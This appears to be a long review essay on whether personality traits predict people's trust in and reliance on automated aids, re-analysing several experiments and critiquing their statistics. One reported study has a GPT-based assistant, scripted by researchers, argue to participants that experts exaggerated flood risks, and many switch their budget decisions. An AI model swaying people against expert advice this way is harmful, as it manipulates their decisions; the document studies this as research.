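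The Big Five did not predict behavior, perhaps because they are too broad or too far removed from the decision to trust. A poor behavioral measure is a less likely explanation, because propensity to trust did predict behavior. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) also cites research in which propensity to trust was related to beliefs, intentions and behavior beyond what traditional personality measures explained.

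Studies of trust between people disagree about whether personality traits explain behavior. Economists often measure trusting behavior with a game in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The experimenter triples that amount, and the stranger decides how much to return. Sharan and Romano cite a trust-game experiment in which personality traits did explain behavior. They explained it best in ambiguous decisions, where it was unclear what to expect, and less well in risky ones.

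Even people's reported trust in a machine sometimes fails to predict their behavior. Sharan and Romano cite a study of a signaling system in which people's trust ratings did not affect how they responded to the signals. Gallimore and colleagues describe an experiment with a robot adviser in which men reported more trust than women, but women asked the robot to choose for them more often. The difference in requests was not statistically significant, but from the trust ratings alone, one would have expected men to ask more often.

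### A medical-screening task

In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, a dissertation at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, Hass (2019) compared stated trust and behavior in the same people. Each of 244 students saw 100 photographs of skin, 48 of which showed cancer. They either judged each photograph themselves or let an automated aid decide, without seeing the aid's answer first, and then learned the correct diagnosis. The students were not told that the aid was right 60% of the time. They believed that good performance could earn them a gift card worth up to $8.

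Before the task, the students completed questionnaires on the Big Five, risk-taking, self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope) and locus of control. They rated their trust in the aid after five practice trials. The table shows how some of these characteristics correlated with that rating and with how often the students used the aid. An asterisk marks p < .05.

| Characteristic | Trust before the task | Use of the aid |
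|---|---|---|
| Internal locus of control | .19* | .06 |
| Self-efficacy | .08 | .01 |
| Agreeableness | .08 | −.04 |
| Conscientiousness | −.02 | .08 |
| Extraversion | .07 | .06 |
| Neuroticism | −.08 | −.09 |
| Openness | −.06 | .02 |
| Risk-taking | .03 | .05 |

Students who believed they controlled what happened to them reported more trust in the aid. Self-efficacy also predicted a more general measure of trust in automation, but no characteristic was significantly related to use of the aid. For agreeableness, the 95% confidence interval for the relation with use runs from about −.17 to .08, which makes a sizable positive relation unlikely.

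Hass concludes that user characteristics predict trust attitudes but not use. That matches which correlations were significant, but it may exaggerate the contrast. Locus of control correlated .19 with trust and .06 with use in the same students, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The two results could also reflect a weak chain in which locus of control affects trust and trust affects use. Trust before the task correlated with use at only .14. If locus of control affected use only through this trust, its correlation with use would be .19 × .14, or about .03.

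For a trait that correlates with trust at .15, the same calculation gives a correlation with use of about .02. A study would need about 17,000 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If trust correlated with use at .60 instead, the trait's correlation with use would be .09, and about 970 participants would be enough. The trait's correlation with use therefore depends as much on the link between trust and use as on the link between the trait and trust.

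The link between agreeableness and trust was also unreliable. In an earlier part of the project with 349 students, more agreeable students reported more trust in automation on two of three questionnaires (r = .13 and .17). Among the 244 students in the screening task, agreeableness was not significantly related to any of the trust measures.

Stated trust and use agreed much better when the students rated the aid again after the task, with a correlation of .62. Because this second rating came after the 100 decisions, the correlation doesn't show that trust drove use. Students may have learned something about the aid that affected both. They may also have inferred their trust from their own behavior, since someone who has just handed 80 photographs over to the aid would find it odd to call it untrustworthy.

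People's stated intentions were an equally poor guide to their behavior. In the earlier part of the project, students judged similar photographs without help, and 84% said they would have used an automated aid if they'd had one. The students who did have one used it for only about 37% of the photographs. The two figures measure different things, since someone who used the aid for a third of the photographs still used it, but a manager relying on the 84% would have expected much heavier use.

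Hass considers 37% too low. Students working without help had been right less than 60% of the time on 56 of the 100 photographs, so the aid would have been the better choice for those. But the students in the screening task were right on 67% of the photographs they judged themselves. One reason may be that the set came from 61 originals, each in two mirror-image versions. At least 39 originals must therefore have appeared twice, and a student who recognized one already knew the diagnosis and didn't need the aid, however much they trusted it.

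### An assistant that argued against experts

In the screening task, none of the Big Five traits was significantly related to trust in the aid or use of it. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) found a trait that was positively related to one and negatively related to the other.

In one study, 407 participants from the United Kingdom read about a fictional city that planned to build an automatic flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting aside money to cover those risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

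Participants then talked to an AI assistant based on GPT-5.4, which used the same prepared arguments with everyone to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It did not openly disagree with the experts or recommend a decision. Its tone was warm for some participants and neutral for others, and it related its explanations to only some participants' backgrounds. Afterward, participants again decided about the budget and rated their confidence in the experts, and they also reported their trust in the assistant. Neither the assistant's tone nor the personalized explanations had a detectable effect on decisions.

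Of the 291 participants who had first approved the budget, 166 (57%) later rejected it. Only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected it switched to approving it. Yazan and colleagues measured reliance as a final decision to reject the budget, taking the first decision into account. They measured persuasion as the drop in confidence in the experts, which averaged 7 points.

Participants rated two kinds of trust. Emotional trust meant feeling secure, comfortable and content about relying on the assistant. Competent trust, despite its name, measured whether they considered the assistant unbiased, honest and "of integrity." The table gives the standardized coefficients, with an asterisk for p < .05.

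| Characteristic | Emotional trust | Competent trust | Persuasion | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | .12* | .14* | −.01 | −.14* |
| Conscientiousness | .21* | .19* | −.03 | .03 |
| Extraversion | .00 | −.08 | .04 | −.08 |
| Neuroticism | .01 | .01 | −.10 | −.11 |
| Openness | −.05 | .03 | −.03 | .04 |
| Self-reported AI literacy | −.09 | −.14* | .08 | .18* |

More agreeable participants reported higher emotional trust (p = .025) and competent trust (p = .020), but relied on the assistant less (p = .032). Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI reported lower competent trust but relied on it more. No Big Five trait predicted persuasion.

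The link between agreeableness and trust fits the carry-over argument, especially because the competent trust items asked about honesty and integrity. The link may also partly reflect the overlap between agreeableness and trust in the BFI-10, which Yazan and colleagues used.

The negative coefficient for reliance is easy to misread. It compares people who made the same first decision and reported equal trust in the assistant. Among participants who had first approved the budget, someone one standard deviation higher in agreeableness was about 6 percentage points less likely to reject it, if their trust was the same. But agreeable people did not have the same trust. They had slightly more, and competent trust went with more reliance. Adding the routes through emotional and competent trust to the direct one gives

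−.14 + (.12 × .11) + (.14 × .21) = −.10.

This total better answers an employer's likely question of whether agreeable people rely on the assistant more or less. If it is about as uncertain as the direct coefficient, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.23 to .03. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that agreeable people relied on the assistant less, but fairly good evidence that their extra trust did not make them rely on it much more.

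The timing of the trust ratings is another reason to prefer the total. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so those who had just sided with the assistant may have rated it higher to justify the decision. An agreeable participant may then have given the same rating because of a trusting nature as a less agreeable one gave after siding with the assistant. Comparing participants with the same rating would therefore make agreeableness look like a cause of lower reliance even if it had no effect. If siding with the assistant correlated with trust at .25, this bias would produce a coefficient of about −.04, so it could explain only part of the −.14.

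Chance could also explain the result. Yazan and colleagues tested five traits as predictors of reliance. If none had an effect and the tests were independent, at least one test would still be significant about 23% of the time.

Yazan and colleagues suggest that highly agreeable participants stuck to the experts' opinion. This is plausible because the participants had two conflicting advisers, so someone reluctant to contradict others still had to go against one of them. The same trait could then increase reliance on a machine when no human disagrees with it. But if agreeable participants had been especially loyal to the experts, their confidence in the experts should also have dropped less than other participants' did, and it did not. They may have deferred to the experts while doubting them as much as everyone else did, but the experiment did not measure deference.

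The results also cannot show whether agreeable participants made better decisions, because Yazan and colleagues designed the task without a correct answer. Their lower reliance could have been good judgment or stubbornness.

Conscientiousness had the highest coefficients for trust of any trait, at about .20, but it had little effect on reliance. Its indirect effect through trust, found by multiplying these coefficients by those from trust to reliance and adding the results, was only about .06, and its direct effect was almost zero. A researcher who had measured only trust would have reported that conscientious people were the most likely to rely on the assistant.

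### A case where trust and behavior agree

Stated trust sometimes corresponds closely to behavior. In the experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a chatbot that gave three wrong answers. They could look up anything, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Participants also rated their trust in chatbots as a source of information.

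A participant one standard deviation higher in trust had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer from the chatbot, and about 1.7 times the odds of accepting a correct one. More trusting participants were also less likely to visit other websites to check the answers. They were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and overall trust had no significant relation to accuracy.

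Participants were also consistent in whether they checked. Eighty-two visited at least one non-AI website for every question, and 63 did so for none. The question itself made practically no difference. People therefore seem to have stable checking habits, at least over six questions in one sitting, so the failure of traits to predict behavior does not mean that behavior is random. But the researchers did not measure the Big Five, so the result doesn't show whether broad traits underlie these habits.

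Participants rated their trust after answering the questions, so these ratings have the same problem as the second rating in the screening task. Someone who had just checked six answers, or none, may have adjusted their view of chatbots to match. This is less likely than with a rating of one particular aid, because the items asked about chatbots in general, but it is still possible.

### What operators bring and what they learn

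Operators' behavior can depart from their disposition partly because they learn how good a system is. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) had participants screen X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid. According to Gallimore and colleagues, dispositional trust and extraversion in this study were related to trust in the aid mainly early on, before participants had a basis for judging it. Trust before use therefore depends largely on disposition, but the trust that develops during use comes mostly from what operators learn about the system.

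A simple model shows how quickly a difference in disposition could fade. Suppose two operators use a detector that is right 70% of the time. One expects it to be right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and both give this first expectation as much weight as ten observed verdicts. After n verdicts, each expects an accuracy of

(10 × first expectation + number of correct verdicts) / (10 + n).

| Verdicts seen | Trusting operator | Skeptical operator | Difference |
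|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 10 | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| 30 | 75% | 67.5% | 7.5 points |
| 100 | 71.8% | 69.1% | 2.7 points |

Over all 100 verdicts, the difference averages about 7 points. A researcher who calculates one reliance rate for the whole session would therefore find a much weaker relation between disposition and reliance than one who looks only at the first ten trials.

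Operators follow an aid without checking more often when it is more accurate. Schuler combined results from 22 publications in which people did a manual task while an imperfect aid helped them with another. When alarms were right 10 percentage points more often, operators followed about 7 points more of them without checking (blind compliance, coefficient .74). For "Clear" verdicts, the increase was about 9 points (blind reliance, coefficient .89). Cross-checking fell as accuracy rose, although only two or three of the publications reported it. Operators switched from mostly checking to mostly following when about 70% of alarms were right, and when about 60% of "Clear" verdicts were.

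These effects are large compared with those of traits. In the screening task, the standard deviation of use was about 30 percentage points. If a trait correlated with use at .15, a person one standard deviation higher in the trait would use the aid 4.5 points more often. By Schuler's estimate, a change of only 6 points in how often alarms are right would shift blind compliance by the same amount.

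However, the meta-analysis compares averages across conditions, and an average can follow accuracy closely even when individuals differ a great deal. The students in the screening task all had the same aid and saw the correct answer after every photograph, yet some used the aid far more than others. In an experiment with 41 participants and a dual task like that of Hidalgo and colleagues, many participants moved toward an extreme strategy as they gained experience, either following the automation or ignoring it. Learning can therefore make operators more different from one another. It explains why first impressions lose their influence, but not why people with the same information settle on different habits.

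Differences in operators' trust may partly reflect luck. In another experiment, 75 participants tried to recognize images they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid, and rated their trust after each of 40 trials. An error by the aid lowered trust more than a correct answer raised it, and lowered it further if the participant's final answer was also wrong. Two operators with identical personalities could therefore come to trust the same aid differently if its errors happened to lead only one of them to wrong final answers.

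Traits might also affect the learning itself. Baer, Matta and colleagues (2018) observe that researchers have limited the role of propensity to trust to the earliest stage of trust. Alarcon and Jessup (2023), in *Propensity to trust and risk aversion*, found that propensity to trust was related to people's initial perceptions and behavior, and risk aversion to how these changed over time. If the same holds for automation, a study that measures trust only before use would miss the influence of risk aversion, and one that averages over a session would not separate the effects of the two traits.

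### Strong situations and triggers

Workload and incentives can also leave personality with little effect on what operators do. Psychologists call a situation strong if it pushes nearly everyone toward the same behavior, as a red traffic light does with drivers, and weak if it leaves people free to act in their own way, as an empty parking lot does.

If a drone operator receives 100 verdicts from an automated system but has time to check only ten, the operator must blindly follow between 90% and 100% of them, whatever their personality. Two operators with very different attitudes can therefore differ by at most 10 percentage points, and random variation may easily hide such a difference.

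Incentives also narrow the choice. Almost everyone who understands the rules will check if a missed threat loses far more points than a check, and almost no one will if a check loses more than a mistake. If operators understand the penalties, personality should therefore influence behavior most when checking and not checking lose about the same number of points on average, which is also when the choice hardly affects their score. The danger is greater when operators misjudge the penalties, because a choice that looks evenly balanced to them may not be.

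Strong situations cannot explain all the weak results. The decision about the flood barrier had no consequences for participants, and nobody told them which choice was correct. Traits should influence decisions more in a weak situation like this, but the largest coefficient for a Big Five trait was only −.14.

Trait activation theory predicts that a demanding situation can bring out a trait. In Lin's drone study, for example, conscientiousness correlated with less reliance on the automation only when participants had many extra events to handle. If heavy workload simply restricted behavior, it should have weakened this correlation.

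The two ideas are compatible because a strong situation reduces how much operators differ in their behavior, while an activated trait accounts for more of the differences that remain. A researcher can tell the two effects apart by reporting both the spread of behavior and its correlation with the trait. In Lin's tank task, the published results imply that the share of recommendations participants followed had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points under both low and high demand. Higher demand therefore did not noticeably reduce the differences between participants, so activation or chance is the better explanation.

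### Where disposition may still matter

A defender of trait explanations can reply that most of these experiments were poorly suited to detecting the influence of disposition. The aids erred often, and many participants saw the right answer after every trial. In real work, a system may be new, it may fail only once a year, or the operator may never find out whether a decision was correct. In each case the operator learns little about its reliability, so disposition could keep its influence.

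For new systems, the reply has some support. Merritt and Ilgen's results suggest that disposition matters most at the start, and Gallimore and colleagues cite research in which propensity to trust had its strongest effect when people had little other information. But this evidence is mostly about ratings, and it concerns the tendency to trust and, in Merritt and Ilgen's study, extraversion. The screening data could test this better, because Hass recorded every decision. If disposition matters early, traits should predict use in the first ten trials better than in the last ten, but Hass reports only the correlation with use over the whole task.

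None of the experiments described here tested whether traits matter when failures are rare. If a detector's "Clear" verdict is wrong once in 1,000 times, an operator who has seen 500 of these verdicts has a 61% chance of never having seen a miss. Operators who have seen no misses cannot tell this detector from one that is wrong once in 10,000 times. A trusting operator and a skeptical one could both work for months without seeing anything to change their minds. Overreliance is most worrying when failures are this rare, but it is also hard to study. If each operator encounters a single failure, the researcher learns only whether that person caught it. Detecting a correlation of .15 between a trait and catching the failure would take about 350 operators, each of whom would have to work long enough to stop expecting a failure.

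Two studies have partly tested tasks without feedback. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants apparently did not learn whether their answers were right, and their habits were as stable as the reply predicts, but the study did not measure the Big Five. Yazan and colleagues did measure them, using an assistant that was new to participants and a decision without feedback. If agreeableness works through trust, it should have increased reliance under these conditions, but it did not. However, each participant made only one decision with the assistant and could side with human experts instead. An operator working alone with a silent detector has no such alternative, and no experiment described here has measured the Big Five in that situation without also telling participants how well the detector was performing.

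## Three experiments with borderline results

Hidalgo and colleagues measured the Big Five in operators who worked alone with a detector, but gave them feedback on their performance after every trial. The 52 students first filled in a survey of 12 characteristics with 28 dimensions, which also covered risk propensity and several decision-making styles. They then did the drone task, with a threat present in 30% of trials.

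The researchers related these dimensions to five behaviors (the four blind responses and cross-checking) and to participants' tracking and detection scores. They called results with p-values below .05 significant and, because the study was exploratory, those with p-values between .05 and .10 marginally significant. They discuss seven results.

| Characteristic | Outcome | Printed β | p |
|---|---|---|---|
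| Risk propensity | Blind reliance | −.021 | .012 |
| Avoidant style (puts off decisions) | Blind reliance | −.045 | .014 |
| Rational style (decides logically) | Blind reliance | −2.351 | .023 |
| Dependent style (seeks others' guidance) | Blind reliance | −.046 | .047 |
| Intuitive style (follows hunches) | Cross-checking | .075 | .056 |
| Agreeableness | Detection score | 4.286 | .083 |
| Risk propensity | Tracking score | −7.978 | .085 |

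Students with higher risk propensity less often relied on the detector's silence without checking. In a sample of about 50, a p-value of .012 corresponds to a correlation of about −.35, with a 95% confidence interval from about −.57 to −.08. This result contradicts the prediction that risk-takers skip more checks, but it fits the idea that looking away from the drifting marker is the risky choice. Higher risk propensity was also linked, more weakly, to lower tracking scores, which fits the same idea.

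If risk-takers relied blindly less often, they presumably looked at the images more, because participants in the experiments that Schuler analyzed almost never reported a threat blindly after a "Clear." Yet Hidalgo and colleagues report no link between risk propensity and cross-checking. Their measure of cross-checking combines both verdicts, so it could have hidden a difference that occurred only after a "Clear."

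No characteristic correlated with compliance. This counts against any explanation in which risk-takers simply mind errors less, because they should then respond differently to alarms too. But with 52 participants, a correlation must reach about .27 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest one.

Hidalgo and colleagues write in the abstract that agreeableness is associated with dependence behaviors, but the only result they describe for it is the link to the detection score, which measures performance. A student can get a high detection score by checking every image quickly or by following a detector that happens to be right. The study therefore offers no evidence that agreeable operators rely on automation either more or less than others.

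### Printed numbers that do not fit

Some of the printed coefficients conflict with how Hidalgo and colleagues describe them. They call the link between rational style and blind reliance a strong positive correlation, but the coefficient is negative. Its size is also impossible, because blind reliance is a rate between 0 and 1 and cannot drop by 2.351 when rational style rises by one point. The coefficient may belong to a different result, since its size would make more sense for an outcome measured in points.

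The negative coefficient for avoidant style means that avoidant students relied blindly on the detector less often when it was silent. The paper instead describes an avoidant person as agreeing without checking when an alarm occurs, which gets both the direction of the effect and the detector's verdict wrong. It also calls the result for dependent style one of the strongest, although its p-value of .047 is the highest of the four significant results.

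The risk propensity scores raise a more serious doubt. The seven ratings on this scale add up to between 7 and 63, and the axis of Hidalgo and colleagues' plot is marked from 35 to 50. Chung and Yang, who work in the same laboratory and used the same scale, report averages that correspond to a sum of about 30, with a standard deviation of about 9. For the plotted scores to be correct, almost all of Hidalgo and colleagues' students would have to be bolder than the average student in Chung and Yang's larger study, and unusually similar to one another.

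One possible explanation is that the researchers did not reverse the answers to the four cautious items. The cautious and bold items would then partly cancel out, producing scores in a narrow band around 40, and a high score would mostly identify people who tend to agree with any questionnaire statement. This is only a conjecture, since Hidalgo and colleagues write that a higher score means more risk-taking. If it is correct, their clearest result is not about risk propensity.

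### Removing outliers

Before testing the correlations, Hidalgo and colleagues used two statistics to identify and remove outliers. Cook's distance measures how much a regression line would move without a given participant. A studentized residual measures how far the participant lies from the line, relative to the usual scatter. The researchers do not report how many participants they removed or whether the results depend on the removal.

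Removing the points farthest from a fitted line makes the remaining data look less scattered than the population is. Suppose 52 students show a correlation of −.25, with a p-value of .07. Two of them have average trait scores but lie 2.5 standard deviations from the line, one above and one below. Dropping both leaves the slope unchanged but reduces the scatter around the line by about 12% and lowers the p-value to .04.

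Chen and Bien (2017), in *Valid Inference Corrected for Outlier Removal*, call this practice "detect-and-forget." In one simulation they used 19 ordinary points and one outlier, removed the point with the largest Cook's distance, and calculated confidence intervals as if they had removed nothing. When the outlier was obvious, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When it was less obvious, the intervals contained the true value less often, because the procedure sometimes removed an ordinary point. Chen and Bien propose intervals that account for the removal.

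### How many results chance would produce

Hidalgo and colleagues do not state how many correlations they tested. If they correlated every one of the 28 dimensions with all five behaviors and both scores, they ran 28 × 7 = 196 tests. Even if no dimension were related to any outcome, about 10 of those tests (196 × .05) would have p-values below .05, and about 10 more would have p-values between .05 and .10.

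The researchers describe four results below .05 and three between .05 and .10, which is fewer than chance alone would produce. If the 196 tests were independent, four or fewer significant results would occur only about 3% of the time. The number may be low because the researchers ran fewer than 196 tests, described only some of the results, or ran tests that overlap. The count is no evidence that personal characteristics matter for these outcomes.

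Two standard corrections set stricter thresholds for individual results. The Bonferroni correction divides .05 by the number of tests, here 196, which keeps the chance of any false positive across all the tests at or below 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it aims to limit false positives to an average of 5% of accepted results. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th one with k × .05 / 196. The researcher finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below this threshold and accepts the first k results.

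| Result | p | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk propensity, blind reliance | .012 | .00026 | .00026 |
| Avoidant style, blind reliance | .014 | .00026 | .00051 |
| Rational style, blind reliance | .023 | .00026 | .00077 |
| Dependent style, blind reliance | .047 | .00026 | .00102 |
| Intuitive style, cross-checking | .056 | .00026 | .00128 |
| Agreeableness, detection score | .083 | .00026 | .00153 |
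| Risk propensity, tracking score | .085 | .00026 | .00179 |

None of the results comes close. The smallest p-value is 47 times the Bonferroni threshold.

These tests are not independent, because some characteristics overlap and an operator who checks more must blindly follow or reject less often. Overlap does not change the expected number of false positives, but it makes them tend to occur together, so a study may have almost none or many. It also makes the Bonferroni correction too strict. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* illustrates this with two identical methods. Including both adds no information but still makes the criterion for significance harder to meet.

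According to *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, the guarantee of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure holds for independent tests and for positively correlated p-values, and a stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli covers other cases. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) also notes that the usual version needs assumptions about how the p-values depend on one another. The choice of version makes no difference here, because no result passes even the less strict one. The result for risk propensity would pass the Bonferroni correction only if the 196 tests were counted as four or fewer.

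All four significant results concern blind reliance, which accounts for 28 of the 196 tests. In 28 tests, chance would produce 1.4 significant results on average, and four or more about 5% of the time. But nobody singled out blind reliance beforehand, and with seven independent outcomes, the chance that at least one would have four or more significant results is about 30%. None of the four results is significant after either correction, even if the corrections count only 28 tests instead of 196.

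Rubin (2024) makes a more basic objection in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*. A researcher who concludes that at least one of several characteristics matters needs a correction, because each test adds a chance of a false positive. But asking only whether risk propensity is related to blind reliance involves one test of that hypothesis, and its chance of a false positive is 5% however many other tests the study contains. On this view, the p-value of .012 needs no adjustment, but a claim that "decision-making style" matters would need one because it combines several dimensions.

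Rubin is right about the error rate of each test, but readers also want to know how many of the reported findings are false. If 10 of the 196 relations were real and the study detected half of them, a 5% error rate per test would produce about 9 false findings alongside the 5 real ones, so roughly two thirds of the significant results would be wrong. The p-value of .012 is a reason to test risk propensity again, but not a reason to believe that the relation exists.

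### A larger study with the same kind of survey

Chung and Yang gave their 130 participants a survey with the same number of characteristics and dimensions. They collected a trust rating after each trial and compared it with a model in which the detector's correct verdicts raise trust and its errors lower it. They then grouped participants by their average trust in the detector and by how far their ratings differed from the model's predictions.

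The 91 "Bayesian decision makers" had fairly high trust that changed about as the model predicted. The 25 "disbelievers" had consistently low trust. The trust of the 14 "oscillators" swung widely. The table compares the groups on some of the characteristics and on how often they followed the detector blindly. The p-values for agreeableness and risk propensity were calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

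| Measure | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.90 | 3.96 | .84 |
| Risk propensity (1 to 9) | 4.20 | 4.15 | 4.83 | .21 |
| Neuroticism (1 to 5) | 2.67 | 3.09 | 2.61 | .046 |
| Extraversion (1 to 5) | 2.99 | 2.74 | 3.54 | .05 |
| High expectations of automation (1 to 5) | 1.88 | 1.55 | 2.14 | .008 |
| Blind following | 42% | 18% | 40% | < .001 |

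Chung and Yang report that the groups differed significantly on seven dimensions: neuroticism, extraversion, intellect (this questionnaire's name for openness), positive mood, belief in distinct gender roles, the expectation that automation will improve one's work, and the belief that automation is nearly perfect. Extraversion is borderline, because its printed test statistic gives a p-value of .0504. Agreeableness and risk propensity did not differ significantly between the groups.

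Chung and Yang corrected for comparing three groups on each dimension, but not for testing 28 dimensions. None of the seven results would remain significant after a Bonferroni or Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 28. But chance alone would produce only 1.4 significant results on average. Excluding extraversion leaves six, and if the tests were independent, chance would produce six or more in about 0.2% of studies. The true figure is higher because the tests are not independent, since cheerful people also tend to be extraverted. Some of these dimensions are probably related to how trust develops, but the data cannot establish which ones.

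Chung and Yang's study used a task and survey similar to those of Hidalgo and colleagues, but it was not an exact replication. It related traits to patterns of stated trust and did not report how traits correlated with behavior. The groups behaved differently, but group membership accounted for only about 11% of the variance in blind following, and a trait could still have contributed to the differences between people in the same group. Chung and Yang also used a single rate of blind following, which could hide opposite effects on responses to alarms and to "Clear." They varied how common threats were, while Hidalgo and colleagues kept this fixed.

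The similar averages also do not prove that agreeableness is irrelevant to trust. The disbelievers scored 0.09 points lower in agreeableness than the Bayesian decision makers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.39 points lower to 0.21 points higher. A difference of 0.39 points would be substantial, at more than half a standard deviation.

A smaller study from the same laboratory, *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), had found such a difference. In the experiment, 45 adults guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses, and at each house a drone recommended whether to send in an armored robot first. Participants showed the same three patterns of trust, and agreeableness differed between the groups (p = .048). In pairwise comparisons, disbelievers were only marginally less agreeable than Bayesian decision makers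 (p = .068) and oscillators (p = .06).

In the abstract, Bhat and colleagues describe disbelievers as less agreeable without the qualification. They compared the groups on eight dimensions, so the result for agreeableness would not survive a correction for multiple comparisons. Both studies used the Mini-IPIP, so the choice of questionnaire cannot explain why the larger study found nothing. The simplest explanation is that the earlier result was due to chance, although the tasks also differed.

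### Agreeableness and trust profiles among drivers

*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* reported a significant result for agreeableness. In the experiment, 70 students played Tetris in a simulated car that drove itself and asked them to take over when it met an obstacle. Some students received only valid requests. For others, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and for the rest, the car failed to make four necessary requests. The students rated their trust every 25 seconds.

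The researchers sorted the students into 31 "believers," whose trust was high and tended to rise, 23 "oscillators," whose trust fluctuated, and 16 "disbelievers," whose trust was low or fell. They report that agreeableness differed between the groups (F(2,67) = 2.452, p = .033) and that oscillators were more agreeable than disbelievers. F is the ratio of the variation between groups to the variation within them. The numbers 2 and 67 are the degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of groups and of participants.

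The printed numbers cannot both be right. When the first degree of freedom is 2, the p-value has a simple formula:

p = (1 + 2F/67)^(−67/2) = (1 + 4.904/67)^(−33.5) = .094.

A p-value of .033 would require an F of about 3.59. The result is significant if the reported p-value is correct, but only "marginally" significant if the reported F is correct.

The published averages for the two agreeableness items help narrow this down. They determine the between-group variation, but the within-group variation also depends on how strongly the items correlate. An F of 2.452 implies a correlation of roughly .3 between being trusting and not finding fault with others. The F of 3.59 needed for a p-value of .033 implies a correlation of roughly −.1, in which case the two items hardly measure a single trait. If they do measure one, the result is probably not significant.

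The groups differed on only one item. Disbelievers agreed more that they tend to find fault with others, while the "trusting" item showed no significant difference (p = .305). The researchers report the p-value for the fault-finding item as .015 in the text and .000 in a table, and the published averages support a value close to .015. Their discussion describes the trait as agreeableness "towards the system," but the item is about other people. The result therefore gives little support to the idea that trust in people carries over to machines. It would fit better with the idea that critical people are critical of machines too.

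A design flaw weakens even that reading. The researchers formed the groups with an algorithm that groups similar people, and the ten personality items were among the 48 measures it used. The algorithm may have separated students partly by their answers to the fault-finding item. If so, testing whether the groups differ on that item is circular, and the usual p-value overstates the evidence. Chung and Yang avoided this problem by forming their groups from trust ratings alone.

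### What "marginally significant" adds

Many psychologists use the label that Hidalgo and colleagues gave to their result for agreeableness. In *The Prevalence of Marginally Significant Results in Psychology Over Time*, Olsson-Collentine, van Assen and Hartgerink (2019) extracted 42,504 p-values between .05 and .10 from psychology journals published between 1985 and 2016. Words such as "marginal" or "approaching" appeared near almost 40% of them. The share ranged from 30% in clinical psychology to 45% in organizational psychology.

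The label is defensible in exploratory research. A team looking for leads may lose more by missing a real relation than by following up a false one, which can justify a more lenient threshold. P-values of .049 and .051 also provide nearly the same evidence. Reporting results above .05 is better than hiding them, and Olsson-Collentine and colleagues agree that such results belong in the literature. Hidalgo and colleagues stated their two thresholds openly and advised readers to interpret the findings cautiously.

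Olsson-Collentine and colleagues object to the label because such p-values are weak evidence. A standard formula, 1 / (−e × p × ln p), gives an upper limit on how strongly a p-value favors a real effect over none, under fairly general assumptions. For the link between agreeableness and detection scores (p = .083), the limit is 1.8 to 1, so a reader who gave the link a 10% chance before the study should now give it at most 17%. For the risk propensity result (p = .012), the same 10% would rise to at most 44%.

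They also point out that the label can hide a change in the standard. Researchers who would have called .04 significant may relax the standard only when a result they like comes out at .06. The limit can rise further. The Association for Psychological Science report *Rise in Reporting p-Values as “Marginally Significant”* describes an earlier survey of journals in which authors had used the term for p-values as high as .18.

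The papers by Hidalgo and colleagues and by Bhat and colleagues both report a marginal result for agreeableness in the results section but state it without qualification in the abstract. A reader who sees only the abstracts would count two findings in favor of agreeableness as a predictor.

Other fields use more cautious wording. *Genetic Correlation Between Brain Imaging Phenotypes and Externalizing Behavior*, which reports 2,967 tests, describes results as "nominal or exploratory" if their p-values were below .05 before correction but not after. By that standard, even the link between risk propensity and blind reliance would be nominal.

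In preregistration, researchers publicly record their hypotheses, outcome measures and analysis methods before they collect data. This would have settled how many tests Hidalgo and colleagues ran and which ones mattered most. If they had registered only two tests, of whether agreeableness and risk propensity predict blind reliance, the Bonferroni threshold would have been .025, and the same p-value for risk propensity would have fallen below it.

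It would also have set the rule for removing outliers in advance, so nobody could choose one to suit the result. The problem Chen and Bien describe would have remained, because even a rule chosen in advance removes the points that fit worst.

Researchers can also register the direction they expect and test only for that direction, which halves the p-value if they are right. The agreeableness result would have been significant, at .042, if the team had predicted that agreeable students would earn higher detection scores. Choosing a direction for risk propensity would have been harder, because there are plausible arguments for both. A team that had registered a prediction that risk-takers rely more on automation would have had to report that the same data did not support it.

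## Statistical reasons for weak effects

Preregistration would have made the results of Hidalgo and colleagues easier to interpret, but their sample of 52 students would still have been too small to detect a weak relation reliably. When a study finds little or no correlation between a trait and reliance, the relation may be real but small, it may be larger but obscured by a small sample or imprecise measures, or it may not exist.

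These explanations predict similar results in small samples and different results in large ones. The table shows the range that would contain 95% of the observed correlations if the measures had no random error.

| True correlation | Range with 52 people | Range with 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −.27 to .27 | −.05 to .05 |
| .15 | −.13 to .41 | .10 to .20 |
| .30 | .03 to .53 | .25 to .35 |

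A team that finds r = .10 with 52 operators cannot rule out any of the three rows. With 1,500 operators, the ranges no longer overlap.

A larger sample does not remove measurement error. If imprecise measures reduce a true correlation of .30 to .15, a study with 1,500 operators will still find about .15. To distinguish this case from a relation that really is small, researchers have to improve the measures and see whether the correlation rises.

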